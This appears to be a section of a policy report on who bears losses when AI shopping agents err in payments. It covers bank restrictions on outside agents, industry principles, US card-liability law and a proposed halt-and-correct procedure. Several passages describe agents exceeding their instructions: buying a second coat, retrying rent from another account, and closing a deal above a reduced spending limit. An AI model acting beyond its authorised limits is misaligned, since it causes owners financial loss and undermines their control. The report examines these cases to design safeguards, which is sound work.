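A bank employee who reviews a freeze can restore a customer's account, but can't cancel the late fee a landlord has already charged. When a chain passes through several companies, each sees only part of it and can stop only its own actions. The table shows who could have done what in the two-coat example.

| Party | What it sees | What it can stop | How it can pass the loss on |
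|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Their own accounts and orders | The agent's permission | By disputing the purchase |
| Agent's developer | The agent's instructions and actions | The agent | By making customers responsible in its terms |
| Shop | Its orders and refunds | A second delivery | By contesting the dispute |
| Bank | Payments, flags and restrictions | Payments and its own freeze | By a chargeback, or by calling the purchase authorised |
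| Landlord | That the rent didn't arrive | Late fees and further debits | By charging the customer fees |

A company can pass on a loss in good faith. A shop that delivered two coats, for example, has good reason to contest a dispute over one of them. But a company has less reason to prevent losses that fall on others. The mistaken freeze cost the owner $145 in fees and the bank almost nothing, so a bank that considered only its own costs might not spend $4 on a review that could have prevented the freeze.

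Reid and colleagues describe similar difficulties among agents with different owners. Each organisation keeps its own logs, and nobody can link them without shared identities and records. An agent can commit its owner to a purchase in seconds, but undoing it requires the other company's cooperation, a dispute or a court.

Joined records can still mislead if companies use the same word differently. Reid and colleagues mention the word "authorised", which means in a card payment that the bank has agreed to pay, but in a dispute that the customer allowed the purchase. A dispute filter that confused the two meanings would reject nearly every honest claim, because the bank has normally approved a card payment before the customer disputes it.

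### One company, shared rules or neither

Reid and colleagues divide groups of agents into three tiers by how much governance their owners share. Each tier has a counterpart in payments.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Payment example | Who can stop the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation in charge | The company that owns every system | Bank of America's dispute filter sets off the bank's own freeze | The bank |
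| Shared rules | The members, or a company that runs the platform | Two banks contest a chargeback for the second coat | Each bank stops its own part, and the card network settles the dispute |
| Open environment | No one | An agent uses its owner's password to log in to a bank that hasn't approved it | No one can stop all of it |

The boundaries aren't always clear. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets some cardholders authorise an agent to buy things, and the shop and both banks can tell that an agent made the purchase. Reid and colleagues nevertheless place it in the open environment. The network's rules cover the payment, but probably not how the agent chose the shop or what it does after a refusal.

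A chain can also pass through all three tiers. The bank in the two-coat example controls its freeze, and Nacha's rules limit how often the landlord's software can retry the rent debit. Neither the bank nor Nacha can stop the agent from trying to pay the rent from an account elsewhere.

### Banks restrict outside agents

In October 2026, weeks after Meta launched its Muse assistant, several large US banks restricted agents that log in to customers' accounts. The table combines details from National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* and The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts*.

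| Company | Date | Policy on outside agents |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 13 October | They may read data through approved services, but not log in or move money |
| Bank of America | 14 October | It limits their access to deposits while it works out who is liable for their payments |
| Citigroup | 16 October | They may read limited data through approved services, but not log in or make transactions |
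| Charles Schwab | 16 October | It blocks unauthorised agents and is developing connections that can't move money |
| Wells Fargo | 24 November (new terms) | Customers may use them at their own risk |

A block on moving money would remove the most dangerous loop in the earlier trigger map, in which an agent responds to a failed rent payment by trying another bank account. It would also address a security problem, because an agent with the customer's password can do everything the customer can, and the bank has no separate record of what it did. Wells Fargo's terms make the customer responsible for the results but don't by themselves prevent any of this.

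Major US banks have blocked AI agents from accessing customer accounts as a precaution. No customers were confirmed to have lost money through the activity that prompted the blocks, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. Morgan Stanley also blocked outside agents, but said it had not seen any rogue ones on its platforms. Each week, Schwab was stopping 10 to 20 attempts to move clients' money.

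Blocking agents from moving money deprives customers of some useful services. An agent can't top up a current account from savings just before a rent debit arrives, so the block could itself start a chain. The agent also can't move idle cash to a better account. A balance of $5,000 earns $5 a year at the average US checking rate of 0.1%, but $165 at 3.3%, the lowest of the alternative rates cited by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo.

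That difference gives banks a commercial reason to keep agents out. Apollo's economist calculated that paying 3% on deposits that now earn nothing would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year, nearly half their combined earnings. JPMorgan is building Smart Cash, its own tool for moving idle cash, and Schwab is introducing an assistant called Charley, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*. The security concerns may be genuine, but the rule also protects the banks' deposits and favors their own products over outside ones.

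Some companies that want agents to make payments criticize the restrictions. Mint reported that Michael Spelfogel, president of the card technology company Cardless, told the Wall Street Journal that banks could delay agents for a year or two but couldn't stop people from using them to spend their own money. Cardless is helping to build services that let agents pay, so he too has a commercial interest.

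Card purchases by agents will probably be hard to stop. JPMorgan has tried to block agents from using its credit cards, but executives at other large banks said that identifying agents was difficult or impossible. Stripe can also get around a block by giving an agent a one-time virtual card for the exact price, then charging the same amount to the customer's real card. Merchants complain that these virtual cards carry higher fees and make returns harder to process. The cards also turn one purchase into two payments, so anyone tracing a mistake has another record to match.

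Merchants are also divided over whether to allow agents. Amazon blocked Muse from making purchases, and United Airlines said it would keep personal assistants out of its booking system. Walmart said it would allow agents and distinguish their purchases from those customers make themselves.

### Principles from six banks

Three weeks before the first of these restrictions, six banks proposed a more open approach. ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce* on 22 September. The Paypers' *Six global banks publish agentic commerce principles* lists the document's five subjects as transparency, safety, privacy and data, choice, and interoperability. InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026) gives more detail, and the next table lists that detail beside the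 problems each principle might reduce.

| Principle | What the banks propose | What it might prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Companies disclose that an agent is involved, whom it acts for and how it decides | A fraud detector mistaking an honest agent for an attacker |
| Safety | Companies check permissions, keep auditable records and include everyone involved in disputes | A bank and a shop refunding the same purchase |
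| Privacy and data | Each company gets only the data it needs, unless the customer agrees to more | A landlord learning about a fraud flag |
| Choice | Customers and merchants can choose among services without unjustified limits | A developer forcing customers to use its own wallet |
| Interoperability | Different agents, payment methods and protocols work together | Messages getting lost between incompatible systems |

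The most important proposal for cascades is to base liability on where a risk or error enters the chain. In the two-coat example, the bank would pay the $145 in fees that followed its mistaken flag. The $200 for the second coat is harder to assign. The agent ordered twice, but only because the shop was slow to confirm, so each company could blame the other. Resolving the dispute would require a record of who sent what and when.

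The principles are voluntary and have no timetable. Adopting them would cost companies money, since developers and shops would have to keep detailed records and take part in disputes they can now avoid. A log of everything people ask their agents to buy would also reveal a great deal about those people. The principles seem to have met little open opposition so far, perhaps because they don't bind anyone.

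They also allow banks to keep agents out. The principle of choice lets each provider decide which services to support based on security, commercial viability or legal requirements. Bank of America and Capital One signed the principles in September and within weeks were restricting agents' access to deposit accounts, though both still let agents use their cards. The banks could defend this as consistent with the principles, but a competitor might reasonably ask what the principle of choice rules out.

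### Who pays for the second coat?

Suppose the owner told the agent to buy one coat, the agent bought two, and the owner disputes the second $200 charge. Who bears the loss depends first on whether the owner authorised the second purchase.

Regulation E limits a customer's loss from an unauthorised debit card payment to at most $500 if they report it in time, and Regulation Z typically limits the loss on a credit card to $50, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq. But these limits may not apply to the second coat. Under Regulation E's official commentary, a customer who gives a relative their card is liable even for purchases that go beyond what the customer allowed, until they tell the bank that the relative may no longer use it. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA), a trade group, argues that customers may likewise be liable for their agents' mistakes. Its members would otherwise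 have to pay for many of those mistakes. It isn't settled whether software counts as a person to whom a customer can give a card.

If the comparison holds, the owner should tell the bank as soon as they stop trusting an agent, so that later purchases count as unauthorised. The bank would then have to act. National Law Review suggests that staff record the agent's name and provider, and that banks be able to replace the customer's credentials on request.

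The test in credit card law is whether the card's user had authority, which depends partly on general legal principles about people who act for others. An instruction to buy one coat gives an agent express authority for one, while an instruction to buy "whatever I need for winter" leaves the agent more discretion and might cover two. When the Mondaq article appeared, courts had not yet applied these principles to autonomous software. Regulation Z also lets cardholders dispute charges for goods they didn't accept, so an owner who refused delivery of the second coat might win without anyone deciding whether the agent was allowed to buy it.

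Some banks are trying to settle by contract whether customers have authorised their agents' transactions. Under Wells Fargo's terms, every transaction by a customer's agent counts as authorised. From January 2027, under Chase's terms, customers who give an agent access will authorise everything it does. But the Electronic Fund Transfer Act doesn't allow customers to sign away the rights it gives them, so a court could decide that a purchase was unauthorised despite the bank's terms.

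Card networks also promise, subject to conditions, that the owner will not be liable for unauthorised purchases. If the bank refunds the owner and files a chargeback, the shop can contest it by showing that the purchase was properly authorised, but nobody has settled what counts as proof when an agent placed the order. AP2's signed mandates might count. The Paypers reports that Chargebacks911, which sells software for recording such evidence, says the networks have launched their agent programmes without settling how to handle disputes and assign liability.

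American Express has made the clearest commitment to cover agents' mistakes. Its page *The next generation of commerce* says the company will protect holders of eligible US credit cards if a registered agent departs from an instruction that the customer confirmed and the agent sent to American Express. An instruction to buy one coat for no more than $200 would probably qualify, since anyone can check whether the agent followed it. But the page describes a future service, and the specification for registering agents was still under development.

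| Point | Status |
|---|---|
| US law limits a customer's loss from unauthorised card payments | Settled |
| A bank can try to recover a refund from the shop by a chargeback | Settled in network rules |
| An agent that exceeds its instructions is like a relative with the card | Opinion of some banks and their trade group |
| A bank's terms can make all of an agent's purchases authorised | Untested |
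| A signed mandate proves what the customer allowed | Opinion of lawyers and vendors |
| American Express covers registered agents' mistakes | A promise for the future |

Deciding what the owner allowed is only part of the problem. The lawyers Wagner and Mushahwar distinguish three cases: a legitimate agent misreads its instructions, a criminal takes over a legitimate agent, or a criminal's agent impersonates a legitimate one. These cases may look alike early in a dispute but could have different legal outcomes. The owner's claim should be strongest in the impersonation case, because it is the closest to ordinary card theft.

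An owner who recovers the $200 may still lose the $145 in fees from the freeze. American Express says it will cover "other reasonable charges directly incurred" because of an agent's mistake. That might include postage for returning the coat. It is less likely to include a landlord's late fee, because the bank's mistaken flag came between the agent's mistake and the fee.

### Official positions

By November 2026, US regulators had not said publicly who pays for an agent's mistake. Mint reported that the OCC gave its examiners a framework that month that puts autonomous payment agents in the highest risk tier. The framework should affect how closely examiners look at a bank, but it doesn't decide a customer's claim. The Treasury was asking banks about AI and payments. According to The Paypers, regulators had privately welcomed the restrictions on outside agents, and officials thought the law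 on authorisation and liability might need clarification.

A CFPB rule on open banking could affect which agents banks must give access to customers' accounts. The version adopted in October 2024 required banks to share account data, without charge, with third parties that a customer had authorised. A federal court stopped the agency from enforcing it, and the first compliance date, 1 April 2026, passed without effect. In August, the CFPB sent a revised proposal to the White House budget office for review. The open questions include whether banks may charge for access and who counts as a customer's authorised representative. Counting agents as representatives would help them read accounts, but wouldn't necessarily let them move money.

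The most detailed official discussion in the United Kingdom is *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on Bank Underground, a blog by Bank of England staff. It raises questions about how to identify agents consistently and how payment law designed for predictable results can apply to unpredictable AI. Posts on the blog don't set the Bank's policy. The Payment Services Regulations 2017 still require prompt refunds of unauthorised payments, but they don't establish whether the owner authorised the second coat.

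The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its strictest requirements short of a ban on systems it lists as high-risk, which must, among other things, keep logs and allow human oversight. The list includes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness but makes an exception for AI used to detect financial fraud. A model that wrongly refuses someone a loan can therefore be subject to stricter rules than one that wrongly freezes their wages. The exception is meant to let banks change fraud detectors quickly as thieves change their methods, but it leaves customers with frozen accounts relying mainly on other laws, such as the GDPR's limits on automated decisions and the refund rules for payments.

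### A shared way to halt and correct

New law may not be the most urgent need. GLEIF (2026), a foundation that oversees a global system of company identifiers, argues that existing law can assign responsibility for agents' payments, but that there is no practical way to show what authority an agent had and to provide evidence in a dispute. GLEIF has an interest in this conclusion because identification is its business. Better evidence would show that the owner asked for one coat, but a court or regulator would still have to decide whether the law treats an agent like a relative with a card.

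Companies can agree on how to stop a chain without waiting for that decision. The procedure needs five things, and current standards provide only some of them.

| What the procedure needs | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Identification of agents | Schemes from Visa, Mastercard and Cloudflare | An issuer everyone trusts, and coverage of agents that don't take part |
| A common case number | AP2's link between a cart and its payment | A number shared by the agent's developer, shop, bank and landlord |
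| A message that withdraws a false flag | Apparently nothing in AP2 or the identity schemes | The message, and a duty to act on it |
| A contact who can halt an agent | Ways to cancel a particular card or payment token | A directory of contacts who must answer quickly |
| A log each party can inspect | AP2's signed receipts | A joined record, and rules on who may see which parts |

EMVCo's proposed shared record of permissions might provide part of the log. The proposal was open for comment until 30 September and was only a basis for possible specifications, according to Digital Transactions' *EMVCo’s Effort to Reinforce Trust in Card-Based Agentic Commerce* (2026). American Express lets merchants share details of a customer's cart, which could help in disputes, but doesn't require them to (Digital Commerce 360, 2026).

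With all five parts in place, the two-coat example might go as follows.

1. On the morning of 2 March, the bank flags the second coat. It opens a case and sends the number to the shop and the agent's developer.
2. The developer's contact pauses the agent's purchases for this owner. The log shows that the agent ordered again because the shop had not confirmed the first order.
3. That afternoon the bank clears the flag and lifts the freeze. It sends a withdrawal with the same case number to every company that received the flag, and each confirms what it has reversed.
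4. The shop takes back one coat and records the refund under that number, so the bank knows not to pay a second one.
5. On 3 March the landlord collects the rent as usual.

The owner pays no fees. If the bank discovered its mistake only on 4 March, it would also have to tell the landlord's bank that the rent payment had failed because of an error, and the landlord's software would have to cancel the $35 fee. The landlord doesn't need to know that anyone suspected fraud.

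Halting the agent would be the hardest step to make reliable. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company cuts its purchasing agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new one. In an open environment, an owner who withdraws an agent's credential also has no dependable way to tell everyone who might accept it. Short-lived credentials reduce the danger. If each one expires after ten minutes, an agent can use its last one for at most ten minutes after the issuer stops renewing them. But the agent then needs 144 credentials a day, and a fault at the issuer would stop every agent that depends on it.

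Criminals could abuse the messages too. A false halt could stop an honest customer's agent from paying the rent, and a false withdrawal of a flag could reopen an account to a thief. Every message therefore needs a verifiable signature. A halt should apply to one customer's agent and expire unless someone renews it. A withdrawal should count only if it comes from the company that raised the flag. However, Reid and colleagues point out that a company's signature on a log entry shows that the company vouches for the entry, not that the action happened.

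Companies may also be reluctant to use the procedure. A bank that withdraws a flag admits a mistake, and the customer could use the admission to claim the $145. A network could counter this by setting a deadline for corrections and making banks that miss it pay more than banks that admit the mistake promptly. Reid and colleagues note that, for large groups of agents, it's unclear what legal protection an operator would have after ordering a halt across several platforms. No standards body has brought the operators together to agree on such a halt.

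The groups now writing rules each lack some of the necessary members. No merchant or agent developer helped write the six banks' paper, although the banks plan to consult both. Visa and Mastercard are among the 26 founding members of an industry group on agent payments described in American Banker's *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group*, but the founders include no large consumer bank or retailer. As a practical start, one bank and one agent developer could agree to exchange the names of staff who can halt an agent, use the same case number and test the procedure on a mistaken purchase. Bank of America is already working with agent providers to avoid cases where customers can't trace money an agent has moved.
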